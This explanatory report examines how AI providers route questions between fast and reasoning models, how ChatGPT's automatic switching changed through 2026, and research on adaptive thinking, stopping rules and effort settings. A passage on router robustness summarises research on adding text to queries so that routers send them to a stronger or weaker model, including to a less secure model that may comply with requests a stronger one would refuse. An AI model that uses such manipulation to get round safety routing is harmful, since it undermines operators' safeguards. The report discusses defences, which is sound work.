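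They then increased the training data more than tenfold, to about 300,000 queries, used a larger network to read the queries, and trained the whole router for the task. The average gain was 1.24 percentage points. They conclude that better routing may need evidence from an attempt at the question, such as the beginning of a model's answer. Using such evidence would make a router more like a cascade.

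A related limit applies to choosing between modes of one model. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of limiting thought in six open reasoning models, each with perfect hindsight. Choosing between no thinking and full thinking in advance never beat setting a separate token cap for each question, and the caps never beat stopping each trace at its own best point. This order is expected, because no thinking and full thinking are the two extremes of a cap, but it means that even a perfect router between the two modes would still leave room for improvement.

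### Hard questions that look easy

Suppose someone asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The question is short and informal, and its nearest neighbours may be simple questions about painkillers that both models answered well. The router then predicts almost no gain from using the slower model and sends the query to the fast one. But the right answer depends on which tablets the person takes and how well their kidneys work, and someone who has to ask is unlikely to recognise a wrong answer.

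None of these evaluations measures how often this happens, but several results give reason to expect it. Li and colleagues think that much of the benefit of routing comes from telling apart broad subjects such as mathematics and code. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, reports that routers trained on preferences can also route by category. Such a router will tend to miss hard questions in a mostly easy category.

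In Garg and Sagtani's experiment, the problem spread to every query. They trained three routers to choose, from four Gemma 4 models, the smallest one that would answer well. The smallest model was enough for 79.3% of the labelled training queries, and after standard training the routers sent every query to it. The same thing happened when they replaced the query features with random numbers or shuffled the labels, so the collapse came from the mix of labels, and the routers had learned nothing about individual queries.

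By the usual measure, such a router is right 79.3% of the time. On the medical exam questions, however, the smallest model chose the right option 42.9% of the time and the largest 83.3%. Garg and Sagtani estimate that the collapse lowers scores on knowledge tests by 13 to 17 percentage points. That estimate is rough, because it includes the effects of biased grading and answers cut off by a token limit, and because they trained and tested the routers on general instructions, not exam questions. They propose training that penalises worse mistakes more heavily, which fits the invented example, where a missed hard query was about six times as bad as a false alarm.

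### Changing the route by changing the words

A router that reads the user's text may choose a different model when the wording changes. *RouterArena* tested this by rewriting 420 queries with paraphrases, synonyms, new grammar and typing errors. Both commercial routers and several academic ones often switched models even though the question was the same. The rewriting was deliberately extreme, so everyday typos probably matter less. Consistency also doesn't prove quality, since a router that sent every query to the same model would get a perfect consistency score.

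People can also exploit this. *Rerouting LLM Routers* showed that adding certain text to almost any query could get it sent to the strong model, and that commercial routers were vulnerable too. According to *RerouteGuard* (2026), such manipulation can raise the operator's costs by sending queries to a stronger model, lower the quality of answers by sending them to a weaker one, or reach a less secure model that may comply with a request the stronger model would have refused.

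One defence is to look for accounts whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends that routers rely on information the application controls, such as the task type or the customer's account level, and never let user text relax the routing rules. This works for a company that knows what each part of its software is for. A general chatbot has much less of this information, and GPT-5's router accepted a request to think hard as a reason to use the slower model. That helps users who already suspect their question is difficult, but the person asking about ibuprofen may not realise that theirs is.

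## What happened when ChatGPT chose the model for its users?

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users had to work out for themselves which model suited a question. That summer, the menu for subscribers included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Of these, only o3 and o4-mini reasoned before answering, but the names didn't make that clear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess", as Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025).

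GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025 with the router described in the last section. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-5 reduced ChatGPT to "a single auto-switching system". Only paying subscribers kept a menu of models, which no longer included GPT-4o and other older models.

### Five days without the old menu

OpenAI changed course on 12 August. By then, Goldman writes, users were mourning models they had treated as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Developers complained of worse performance, and many people disliked having no say in which model answered them.

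Bugs in the router caused part of the trouble, and OpenAI said it had fixed them. A faulty router can make a good model look bad, because the user knows only that GPT-5 gave a weak answer.

This makes the backlash poor evidence about routing in general. People were also reacting to losing GPT-4o and to GPT-5's manner, which OpenAI made warmer on 15 August after complaints that it was too reserved. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

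The 12 August update offered three modes. Auto left the choice to the router, while Fast and Thinking let the user choose. GPT-4o returned for all paying subscribers, who could also turn on a setting to bring back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. This restored much of the old menu alongside the new modes.

Altman expected most users to want Auto. But *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, argued that complexity can only be moved around, and that users have to compensate when the router fails.

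In September, OpenAI divided Thinking into levels. Plus and Business subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, and Pro subscribers also got Light and Heavy. Standard became the default. Plus subscribers had previously been on the equivalent of Extended, so those who selected Thinking now got less thinking unless they changed the level. OpenAI explained that some users had found GPT-5 Thinking too slow.

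### Routing people in distress

When a conversation showed signs of acute distress, OpenAI's router also sent that part of it to a reasoning model, for reasons that had little to do with difficulty.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI switched the router to send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, instead of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had updated Instant and reported that it now handled them as well as Thinking did. Instant could also reply sooner. The change applied to people on Auto and to people who had selected a different non-reasoning model, so the router could override a user's own choice.

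A router trained only to predict correct answers would probably treat a message such as "I can't do this any more" like small talk, because it isn't difficult in the way a competition problem is. In the formula from the last section, OpenAI had in effect changed v from the value of a correct answer to the value of a safe and prompt one.

### The end of automatic switching for free users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, to reasoning models. They would now get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice", but it also wrote that users could "still" choose reasoning. If they could already select it manually, the change reduced their options.

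The technology magazine WIRED reported another reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. An unnamed source familiar with the situation said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. The claim about daily use is plausible, but it rests on one anonymous source and came without figures.

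Shortly after the launch, Altman said that reasoning use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Plus subscribers were paying for ChatGPT and could choose reasoning models from the menu even before the router, so their starting figure of 7% is strikingly low.

The increase doesn't show that the extra reasoning went to the questions that needed it. The router also may not have caused all of it, because GPT-5 replaced the models themselves. The figures do suggest why automatic switching was expensive. Suppose they refer to queries, and a reasoning query takes ten times the compute of a fast one, as in the invented example in the last section. A hundred queries from free users would then go from about 109 units of compute to 163, an increase of about 50%. A hundred from Plus subscribers would go from 163 to 316, nearly double.

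Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the December change as a bet that many free users would never check which model they were using. That is a guess about OpenAI's motive, but Altman's figures suggest that many free users indeed wouldn't check.

Both news sites also reported that the change ended the routing of distressed users' conversations to reasoning models. But OpenAI had already moved those conversations to the fast model in October, according to its log.

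### Less thinking under the same name

Selecting a level by hand doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of thinking, because the provider can change what the level does. OpenAI did this twice in early 2026 with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

On 10 January, OpenAI lowered the thinking time for Standard and Light after observing that users preferred faster responses. The same update lowered Extended by mistake. On 3 February, OpenAI made another small cut to Standard. The next day, it restored Extended and published a single entry describing all these changes.

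For 25 days, subscribers who had chosen Extended because their questions were hard got less thinking than before, although the setting's name stayed the same. They had no way to see this under-allocation, so someone who noticed worse answers in late January might well have blamed the model or their own prompts. OpenAI's entry doesn't give the size of the cuts or their effect on accuracy, so it's unclear how much harm they did.

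OpenAI described such adjustments as routine. It periodically changes default thinking times based on experiments, balancing answer quality against speed, and tunes each model separately. Thinking levels, like developers' effort settings, may therefore need to be retested on each new model.

### From a router to a slider

For paying subscribers, automatic switching first became harder to find and then disappeared. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced the main menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved the router behind a Configure button as an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking". The option stayed on for people whose last chat had used Auto.

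That spring, the technology news site TechRadar pointed out that the new menu's Instant option ran GPT-5.3 while Thinking ran GPT-5.5. People who chose a quick answer therefore also got an older model. OpenAI moved Instant to GPT-5.5 in May.

In April 2026, OpenAI also introduced Fast answers, a feature that automatically gives quick responses to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. It applies on every plan, including the free one, which had lost automatic switching to reasoning. Users can turn it off in the settings.

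In June, OpenAI renamed the thinking levels. Standard became Medium, Extended became High, Heavy became Extra High, and Light disappeared. In August, OpenAI added a slider for choosing among the levels and a Think button for free users, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI wrote that moving up from Instant should feel like the same model taking more time, not like a switch to a model with a different tone.

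On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers too, except for safety reasons. OpenAI says that telling ChatGPT to "think harder" doesn't change the thinking level on these plans. A year earlier, the router had treated such requests as a signal to use the reasoning model.

The table shows which levels were available on each plan in late October 2026, after GPT-6 arrived, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Administrators can restrict the models available in Business and Enterprise workspaces.

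| Plan | Thinking levels |
| --- | --- |
| Free and Go | Instant, with a Think button for harder questions |
| Plus | Instant, Medium, High |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro |

The slider changes how much GPT-6 Sol thinks at each level from Instant to Extra High. Moving to Pro, the final level, also changes the model to one powered by GPT-6 Astra. On accounts that already have GPT-6.2, OpenAI uses GPT-6.2 instead of GPT-6 Sol for the levels up to Extra High.

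Free and Go users get a smaller model called Luna at both of their settings, so the Think button gives them more reasoning but not a stronger model. OpenAI's release notes call the model GPT-6 Luna, while its help page calls it GPT-5.6 Luna.

ChatGPT still changes the model automatically when a subscriber reaches certain limits. On the $200 Pro plan, someone who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, an older model three steps down the slider. At other thinking limits, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". Some earlier fallbacks, such as GPT-5.5 Instant Mini in July 2026, didn't appear in the menu. These switches don't take the difficulty of the question into account, so the hardest problem of the week may get the least thought if it comes last.

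Business customers have kept a form of automatic switching. ChatGPT can add reasoning to their questions even when they have selected Instant. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls whether this happens, and the extra reasoning may count against the customer's reasoning allowance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

### Who should choose?

Automatic choice is most useful to people who never open the model menu. The Decoder points out that most users don't know ChatGPT has different models, and that many who do can't tell which one suits their question. The person in the last section who asked about ibuprofen is unlikely to press Think. A router might send the question to a reasoning model, although evaluations of routers on hard queries give little confidence that it would.

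One argument for manual choice is predictability. Anand Chowdhary, cofounder of the software company FirstQuadrant, told Goldman: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Someone who selects High for every tax question at least knows what they asked for, as long as the setting keeps the same meaning. They also have information the router lacks, such as whether a wrong answer would waste an afternoon or lead to a fine.

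The user and the provider therefore each have part of the information the routing formula requires. The user knows what a correct answer is worth, while the provider has seen millions of similar questions and can better estimate how often the fast model fails on them. ChatGPT's slider uses the user's knowledge and mostly discards the provider's. It may not capture much of the user's knowledge either, if most people leave it at the default setting.

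Some users prefer fast answers, and for most questions that's sensible, since extra thinking adds little when the fast model already gets the answer right. The Decoder goes too far in advising anyone who wants quality to avoid ChatGPT's "Answer now" button, which cuts thinking short.

This preference is hard for a company to measure because users notice delays but often miss errors. A test that counts daily visits or satisfied users will therefore tend to favour quick answers, even when they are less accurate.

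GPT-6 may ease the conflict a little. It can begin its answer while it is still thinking and add findings later, which shortens the wait without reducing the reasoning. The risk is that the first part is wrong and the reader leaves before the correction appears.

OpenAI also has a financial interest in the choice. Longer reasoning brings in more money from developers, who pay by the token. But ChatGPT subscribers pay a monthly fee and free users pay nothing, so longer reasoning within their usage limits only adds to OpenAI's costs. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads on the free and Go plans, which gives it another reason to want people to return often. A company with these incentives may well value a correct answer less than its users do.

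None of this proves that OpenAI made these decisions because of cost. A company that believed people preferred quick answers could have made the same changes. In August 2026, OpenAI also gave free users unlimited text chats, so it was evidently willing to spend money on them, but on many cheap answers rather than on automatic reasoning for hard questions.

OpenAI could have tested whether users lost anything by keeping automatic switching for a random group of free users after December 2025 and comparing the accuracy of the answers that they and other free users got to hard questions. It cited choice and user preference as reasons for the change, but gave no accuracy figures.

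OpenAI had already moved part of the router's job into the models. In November 2025, a month before free users lost automatic switching, it released GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model that could do some light reasoning when a question seemed harder.

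## Can a model judge for itself how much thought a question needs?

In February 2026, three months after GPT-5.1 Instant, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's launch announcement said that developers could previously only turn thinking on or off. With adaptive thinking, the developer sets an effort level, and the model chooses on each request whether to think and when to stop.

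Anthropic's engineers found that Opus 4.6 concentrated on the hardest parts of a task without being told to and moved quickly through the easy parts. In its announcement of the model, Anthropic also acknowledged that the model's extra care could add cost and delay on simple problems, and recommended that users who noticed overthinking lower the effort setting from high to medium.

### What the model gets to decide

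At higher effort levels, the model mostly decides when to stop thinking, and at lower levels it also decides whether to think at all. According to Anthropic, Claude always thinks at xhigh and max, and almost always at high. At medium it may skip thinking on simple queries, and at low it skips thinking on simple tasks. In agent work, however, Claude can skip thinking at any level if a request only processes the result of a tool call.

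Developers have gradually lost the option to turn thinking off. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 don't think unless the developer turns adaptive thinking on. On Claude 5 and later models, it is on by default, and Anthropic doesn't let developers turn it off at all on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Developers can still turn it off on Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below.

The wording of a message also affects whether Claude thinks. Adding "Please think hard before responding" makes Claude more likely to think on that turn, though the effect can depend on the exact phrase. Anthropic warns that steering Claude towards less thinking may reduce quality on tasks that need reasoning.

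Anthropic describes Claude as weighing a request's complexity and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer, but doesn't report how often Claude judges this correctly. Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, claims that adaptive thinking reliably performs better than a fixed thinking budget. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how often Claude skips thinking it needed.

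A developer could measure how often Claude gets a question wrong because it skipped thinking. When Claude skips thinking, the response contains no thinking block, so software can collect those questions and run them again at the xhigh effort setting, where the model always thinks. If accuracy over many runs rose from 90% to 96%, about six in every hundred of the original answers would have been wrong for that reason.

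### When should it stop?

In principle, a model should keep reasoning as long as the expected gain from the next stretch is greater than its cost:

v × Δp > c

As in the routing formula, v is the value of a correct answer. Δp is the expected rise in the chance of a correct answer, and c is the cost of the next stretch, including the user's wait.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 20 cents and 1,000 thinking tokens cost 1 cent. Another 1,000 tokens are then worth buying only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. If they would raise it from 60% to 75%, the model should continue. If the next 1,000 would raise it only to 79%, the model should stop before using them.

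The "next stretch" has to be long enough, though. On a hard problem, the first 3,000 tokens might produce nothing and the next 1,000 might raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. All 4,000 tokens together cost 4 cents and are worth 8 cents, but a model that looked only 1,000 tokens ahead would stop immediately. The full rule is therefore to stop only when no continuation of any length is worth its cost.

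To follow this rule, the model has to estimate how likely its current answer is to be right and how much more reasoning would improve it. It also has to estimate v using only the effort setting and the prompt. This can be hard because, for example, people who ask a model to check a dosage rarely state how much harm a mistake could do.

### Confident and wrong

A model that is 97% sure of its answer can expect to gain at most three percentage points of accuracy from more reasoning. That is below the five-point threshold in the example, so it stops.

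This is sensible if the model really is right 97% of the time. But suppose answers of this kind are right only 70% of the time, and a 1,000-token check would raise this to 85%. The check would be worth 3 cents and cost 1 cent, but the model would skip it and could give a quick wrong answer to the question about ibuprofen.

A higher effort setting helps with mild overconfidence. If it makes the model act as though a correct answer were worth $1, the threshold for checking falls to one percentage point, so a model that is 97% sure of its answer will still check it, but one that is 99.5% sure won't. Underconfidence is a cause of overthinking, since a model that doubts a correct answer keeps looking for a better one.

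Nobody knows Δp for a new question, so developers and researchers approximate the rule. They can predict the benefit of thinking before it starts, penalize the model for using tokens during training, or monitor the reasoning for signs that it has stopped helping.

### Choosing a mode before the first token

ThinkSwitcher, a method from 2025, decides how much thought a question needs before any reasoning begins. Guan and colleagues adapted it for their comparison of ways to limit thought.

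1. The model answers each training question many times, both with no thinking and after full thinking.
2. A predictor learns to estimate the two success rates from features of the question.
3. For a new question, the software subtracts one estimate from the other and turns thinking on if the difference exceeds a threshold.

This is the same comparison that an external router makes, applied to two modes of one model. It has the same weakness with hard questions that look easy.

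A mode switch also saves little when most questions benefit from thinking. Without thinking, the six models in the comparison averaged 69% on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 13% on the much harder AIME. With full thinking, they averaged 95% and 67%. A mode switch can therefore safely skip thinking on many MATH500 problems but few AIME problems.

### Charging for length

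Rewards that penalize length build the stopping rule into training. The simplest, described earlier for effort levels, is C − λ × n, where C is the score for correctness, n is the number of thinking tokens and λ is the penalty per token. The table applies this reward to two invented questions, with λ set to 0.00002.

| Question | Attempt | Tokens | Chance of being correct | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
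| Easy | Short | 500 | 99% | 0.98 |
| Easy | Long | 3,000 | 99% | 0.93 |
| Hard | Quick guess | 500 | 0% | −0.01 |
| Hard | Long | 20,000 | 30% | −0.10 |

The penalty works as intended on the easy question, where it favours the short solution. On the hard question, it makes a guess that is always wrong score higher than a long attempt that succeeds 30% of the time. The long attempt would have to succeed more than 39% of the time to beat the guess. A model trained on this reward learns to give quick wrong answers to hard questions like this one, which looks the same as overconfidence from outside.

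Whether giving up is a mistake depends on how much the answer is worth. At $10 per million tokens, this λ implies that a correct answer is worth 50 cents. The long attempt costs 20 cents and has a 30% chance of success, so its expected value is only 15 cents and the model is right to give up. But an engineer who would pay $50 for the solution would want the model to try. This problem arises because λ assigns the same value to every correct answer, while people often care most about the hard questions.

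Training adds another problem, because success rates change as the model learns. If practice raised the long attempt's success rate to 60%, its reward would be 0.20, far better than the guess. But the penalty discourages long attempts while they still mostly fail, so the model may never get that practice. Halving λ would make the long attempt worthwhile from the start, but it would also weaken the push for brevity on easy questions.

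Another option is to reward brevity only in correct answers. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Know When to Stop*. The shortest correct attempt at a problem earned a bonus of 0.2, and a correct attempt ten times as long earned 0.02. Wrong attempts earned no bonus, so no wrong answer, however short, could outscore a correct one.

Training with the bonus gave almost the same average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks as the same training without it, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 61.8% to 58.5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the model becoming worse at correcting its own wrong intermediate answers. That is plausible, since correcting an answer takes extra tokens and the bonus rewards attempts that don't use them.

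### Giving credit to parts of a trace

A length penalty treats every token alike, but the same trace can contain both useful and harmful reasoning. Lee and colleagues' main proposal, DASH, scores the parts of a trace separately.

It builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem (16 in this study), and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It then makes every token in a better-than-average attempt more likely and every token in a worse one less likely. If an attempt reaches the right answer but then abandons it for a wrong one, GRPO makes all of its tokens less likely, including those in the reasoning that led to the right answer.

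DASH uses the answers that models often write while reasoning, in phrases such as "the answer is 17". Software finds these answers, compares each with the known solution and divides the trace at those points. For example, a 12,000-token trace for a problem whose answer is 17 might give 12 at token 4,000, 17 at tokens 6,000 and 7,000, and finally 20.

The first 4,000 tokens get a little credit because the trace eventually reached the right answer. The stretch that led from 12 to the right answer, 17, gets full credit. The next 1,000 tokens get less because they only confirmed the answer. The last 5,000 get a penalty that grows to as much as three times its starting size, so that the model learns not to wander after a correct answer. The trace as a whole also scores higher than one that never found 17.

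Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small open reasoning model, on 16,500 mathematics problems. They tried DASH with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes a length bias. The average in the table also includes two other benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
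| GRPO | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

DASH's average gains are small: 0.5 points over GRPO and 1.3 over Dr. GRPO. Lee and colleagues claim the best score on AIME 2025 for DASH, but in their own results, Dr. GRPO without DASH scores 2.8 points higher. The exam has only 30 questions, so one question is worth about 3.3 points, more than either this loss or the 3.1-point gain on the 2024 exam.

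Two larger models from other families also improved when DASH was added to GRPO. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 4.1 points on average and OLMO-3-think gained 1.5, so the effect probably isn't limited to one model.

Despite the paper's title, DASH barely changed how long the model thought. Adding it to Dr. GRPO left responses almost exactly the same length, although the model abandoned fewer approaches. DASH therefore seems to improve how the model uses its tokens, but it gives little evidence that a model can learn to stop at the right time. It also needs problems with answers that software can check, which excludes most questions about contracts or medicine.

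### Stopping in the middle

Early exit methods monitor a model's reasoning without changing its training. One such method, ThinkBrake, checks whether to stop at the end of each step. It subtracts the log probability of the marker that would end the reasoning from the log probability of the most likely token that would continue it. If the difference is at or below a threshold, the software ends the reasoning and the model answers.

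For example, the model might give "Wait" a probability of 40% and the end marker 30%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would stop the model here, although the model was slightly more likely to write "Wait". With a threshold of zero, the software would stop the model only when the end marker was at least as likely as any other token.

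Other methods prompt the model for a trial answer at intervals or measure its uncertainty. All of these signals come from the model itself, so confidence in a wrong answer can trigger an early exit, just as it can make the model stop too soon without these methods. Early exit also can only shorten reasoning, so it doesn't help when the model has already stopped too soon.

### How much better could stopping be?

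In a comparison from October 2026, Guan and colleagues measured how much models could gain by stopping their reasoning at the right point. They tested gpt-oss-20b, two Qwen3 thinking models and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The 963 questions came from the AIME, MATH500, the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

Each model wrote 16 reasoning traces per question. The researchers cut every trace at points about 256 tokens apart and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. This showed how the chance of a correct answer changed along a single trace.

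On average, 64% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 points below that peak. MATH500 had a larger share of its tokens after the peak than GPQA-Diamond (79% versus 61%), but a smaller drop in accuracy (less than 2 points versus 17).

The best stopping point also differed between attempts at the same question. The share of tokens after the peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces from the same model. A method that sets the amount of thinking from the question alone can't adjust for this variation, however accurately it estimates difficulty.

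The next table shows how well each strategy could do with perfect hindsight. Full thinking scored 72.3%.

| Strategy | Share of full token budget needed to match full thinking | Highest possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No thinking or full thinking for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
| A separate token cap for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| A separate stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | about 81% |

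These figures overstate what a real method could achieve. They rely on choosing, in hindsight, the cut with the most correct trial answers, and some cuts come out on top by luck. When the researchers used four trial answers per cut instead of 16, the apparent loss from overthinking rose from 9.0 points to 11.1, which suggests that using more than 16 would bring it below 9.0. Luck may matter most on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, so the model can guess correctly.

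Guan and colleagues also tested one real method for each strategy: ThinkSwitcher for modes, Predictive Scheduling for token caps and ThinkBrake for early exit. Each fell short of what its strategy could achieve with hindsight. The token counts left out the computation each method uses to decide.

The experiment can't show how often the models stopped too soon, because it only shortened traces they had already finished. If a model stopped reasoning just before it would have found the answer, the measurements would show little overthinking in its trace.

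### Scoring both errors at once

A test that contains only hard questions rewards a model for always thinking at length, and one that counts only tokens rewards it for never thinking. *OptimalThinkingBench* combines two sets of questions to avoid this. Its score for easy questions, a, is accuracy reduced by a penalty for thinking tokens. Its score for hard ones, b, is plain accuracy. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

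F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't make up for failure on one set with success on the other. The table shows some of the benchmark's 2025 results for models running without a thinking mode.

| Model | Easy questions (a) | Hard questions (b) | Overall (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
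| GPT-4.1 | 97.1 | 21.7 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |

An ordinary average would give GPT-4o 52.6, which would hide its failure on nine out of ten hard questions. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how well current models with adaptive thinking allocate their effort.

A model can also score low on the hard questions for reasons other than too little thought. Mistral Small 3.2 wrote an average of 4,307 tokens on them and got 9.1% right, while Sonnet 4 wrote an average of 2,229 and got 32.1% right. Many of the questions were probably too hard for Mistral's model, however much it wrote.

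Guan and colleagues' own benchmark, OTBench, is better for evaluating methods that cut reasoning short. It compares each method with the best possible stopping points for the same model and traces, so a weak model doesn't make a good method look bad. Stopping too early lowers accuracy, and stopping too late uses more tokens. But the stopping points can't go beyond the end of the trace the model originally wrote, so OTBench can't measure whether the model should have kept going.

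## How much accuracy is lost when a hard task gets little thought?

Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning than right ones. Difficulty alone can produce this pattern, because hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. The pattern therefore doesn't show that models would do better by thinking less. In this invented example, one model answers the same 200 questions at two effort levels.

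| Questions | Effort | Tokens per answer | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 easy | Low | 500 | 95 |
| 100 easy | High | 1,000 | 97 |
| 100 hard | Low | 2,000 | 30 |
| 100 hard | High | 10,000 | 50 |

Going from low to high effort raised the number of correct answers from 125 to 147, and 20 of the 22 extra ones were on hard questions. At high effort, the wrong answers took about 9,500 tokens on average and the right ones about 4,100, but that gap alone doesn't show that long reasoning does harm.

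Comparing several attempts at one question doesn't show what effort does either, because an attempt that goes wrong early may run long while the model tries to recover. Measuring the effect of effort requires changing the setting while keeping the model and the questions the same.

### Two long tasks

OpenAI published one such comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows from 55 fields. Sol's best score was 53.6, 13.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. At medium effort it was 11.4 points ahead, so the lower setting reduced its score by only 1.7 points. OpenAI estimates that Sol at medium effort cost about a quarter as much to run as Fable 5.

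These tasks are hard, since even the best score is little more than half the maximum, yet medium effort lowered the average score only slightly. That average could still hide larger losses on some workflows. A drop of 17 points on a tenth of them and none on the rest would produce the same average. Medium also isn't the lowest setting, so low effort might lose much more.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests, gives a wider comparison. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. People can solve all of them. The comparison covers six effort levels in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

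In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations (compaction). Costs are for the whole test.

| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
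| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, low effort scored 45 points lower than max and cost 46% more. The extra cost probably came from wasted moves. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that hasn't understood the game keeps trying things, and each extra move uses more tokens. In agent work, a setting that saves tokens at each step can therefore increase the total cost of the job.

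Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning turned off ("none") as it did on "low". This may be because it then did more of its working in the notes, which the Standard harness keeps. It could also be chance, if each setting had only one run.

### Low effort or a poor memory?

At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter harness on the same games. Most of the loss in the Standard harness therefore came from low effort combined with poor memory. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work it out again from its notes, and at low effort it may not do enough of that. Across the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

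OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been using its compute badly and didn't need more. In the older setup, the software dropped the oldest text when the conversation outgrew its limit, so Sol lost its early observations and moves. It also spent much of each game with a nearly full context window (the text a model can take into account at once), which can slightly impair performance. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, Sol did better with fewer output tokens and less thinking before each move once the software kept its reasoning and used compaction.

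A company has an obvious interest in using the set-up that makes its model look best. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as long as all customers can use them and the cost is reported clearly. The settings also matter to developers whose agents fail on long tasks, because they may pay for higher effort when the problem is that the agent has lost its earlier work.

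### Does the gap grow with difficulty?

More thinking has the most room to improve accuracy on questions that the model sometimes solves. Easy questions leave little room for improvement, and problems that the model can't solve at any effort setting leave none.

Astra's results fit the first half of this account. The gap between low and max effort was 0.6 points in the harness where the games were easy for it, and 45 points in the one where they were hard. But this may not be a general rule, since the tasks in Agents' Last Exam were hard and the gap between medium and the best setting was still small.

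ARC Prize's *Results* lists the GPT-5.6 models' best scores as 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which both use static puzzles, and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Even a large effect of effort would be hard to see at the top of ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have all since reached 98.5%. ARC Prize also notes in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that scores typically level off as a model's thinking time increases, so the last increase in effort tends to add less than earlier ones. For Astra in the Standard harness, going from low to medium added 21 points, while going from xhigh to max added three.

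Someone who wants to save money can also keep the effort high and use a smaller model. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran all three GPT-5.6 models at max effort on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. Sol scored 59 at $1.04 per task, Terra 55 at about half that cost, and Luna 51 at about a fifth. At various effort levels, Sol and Luna had some of the best scores available for their price. A developer would have to test whether Sol at a lower setting beats Luna at max effort on a given job.

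### Higher effort, lower score

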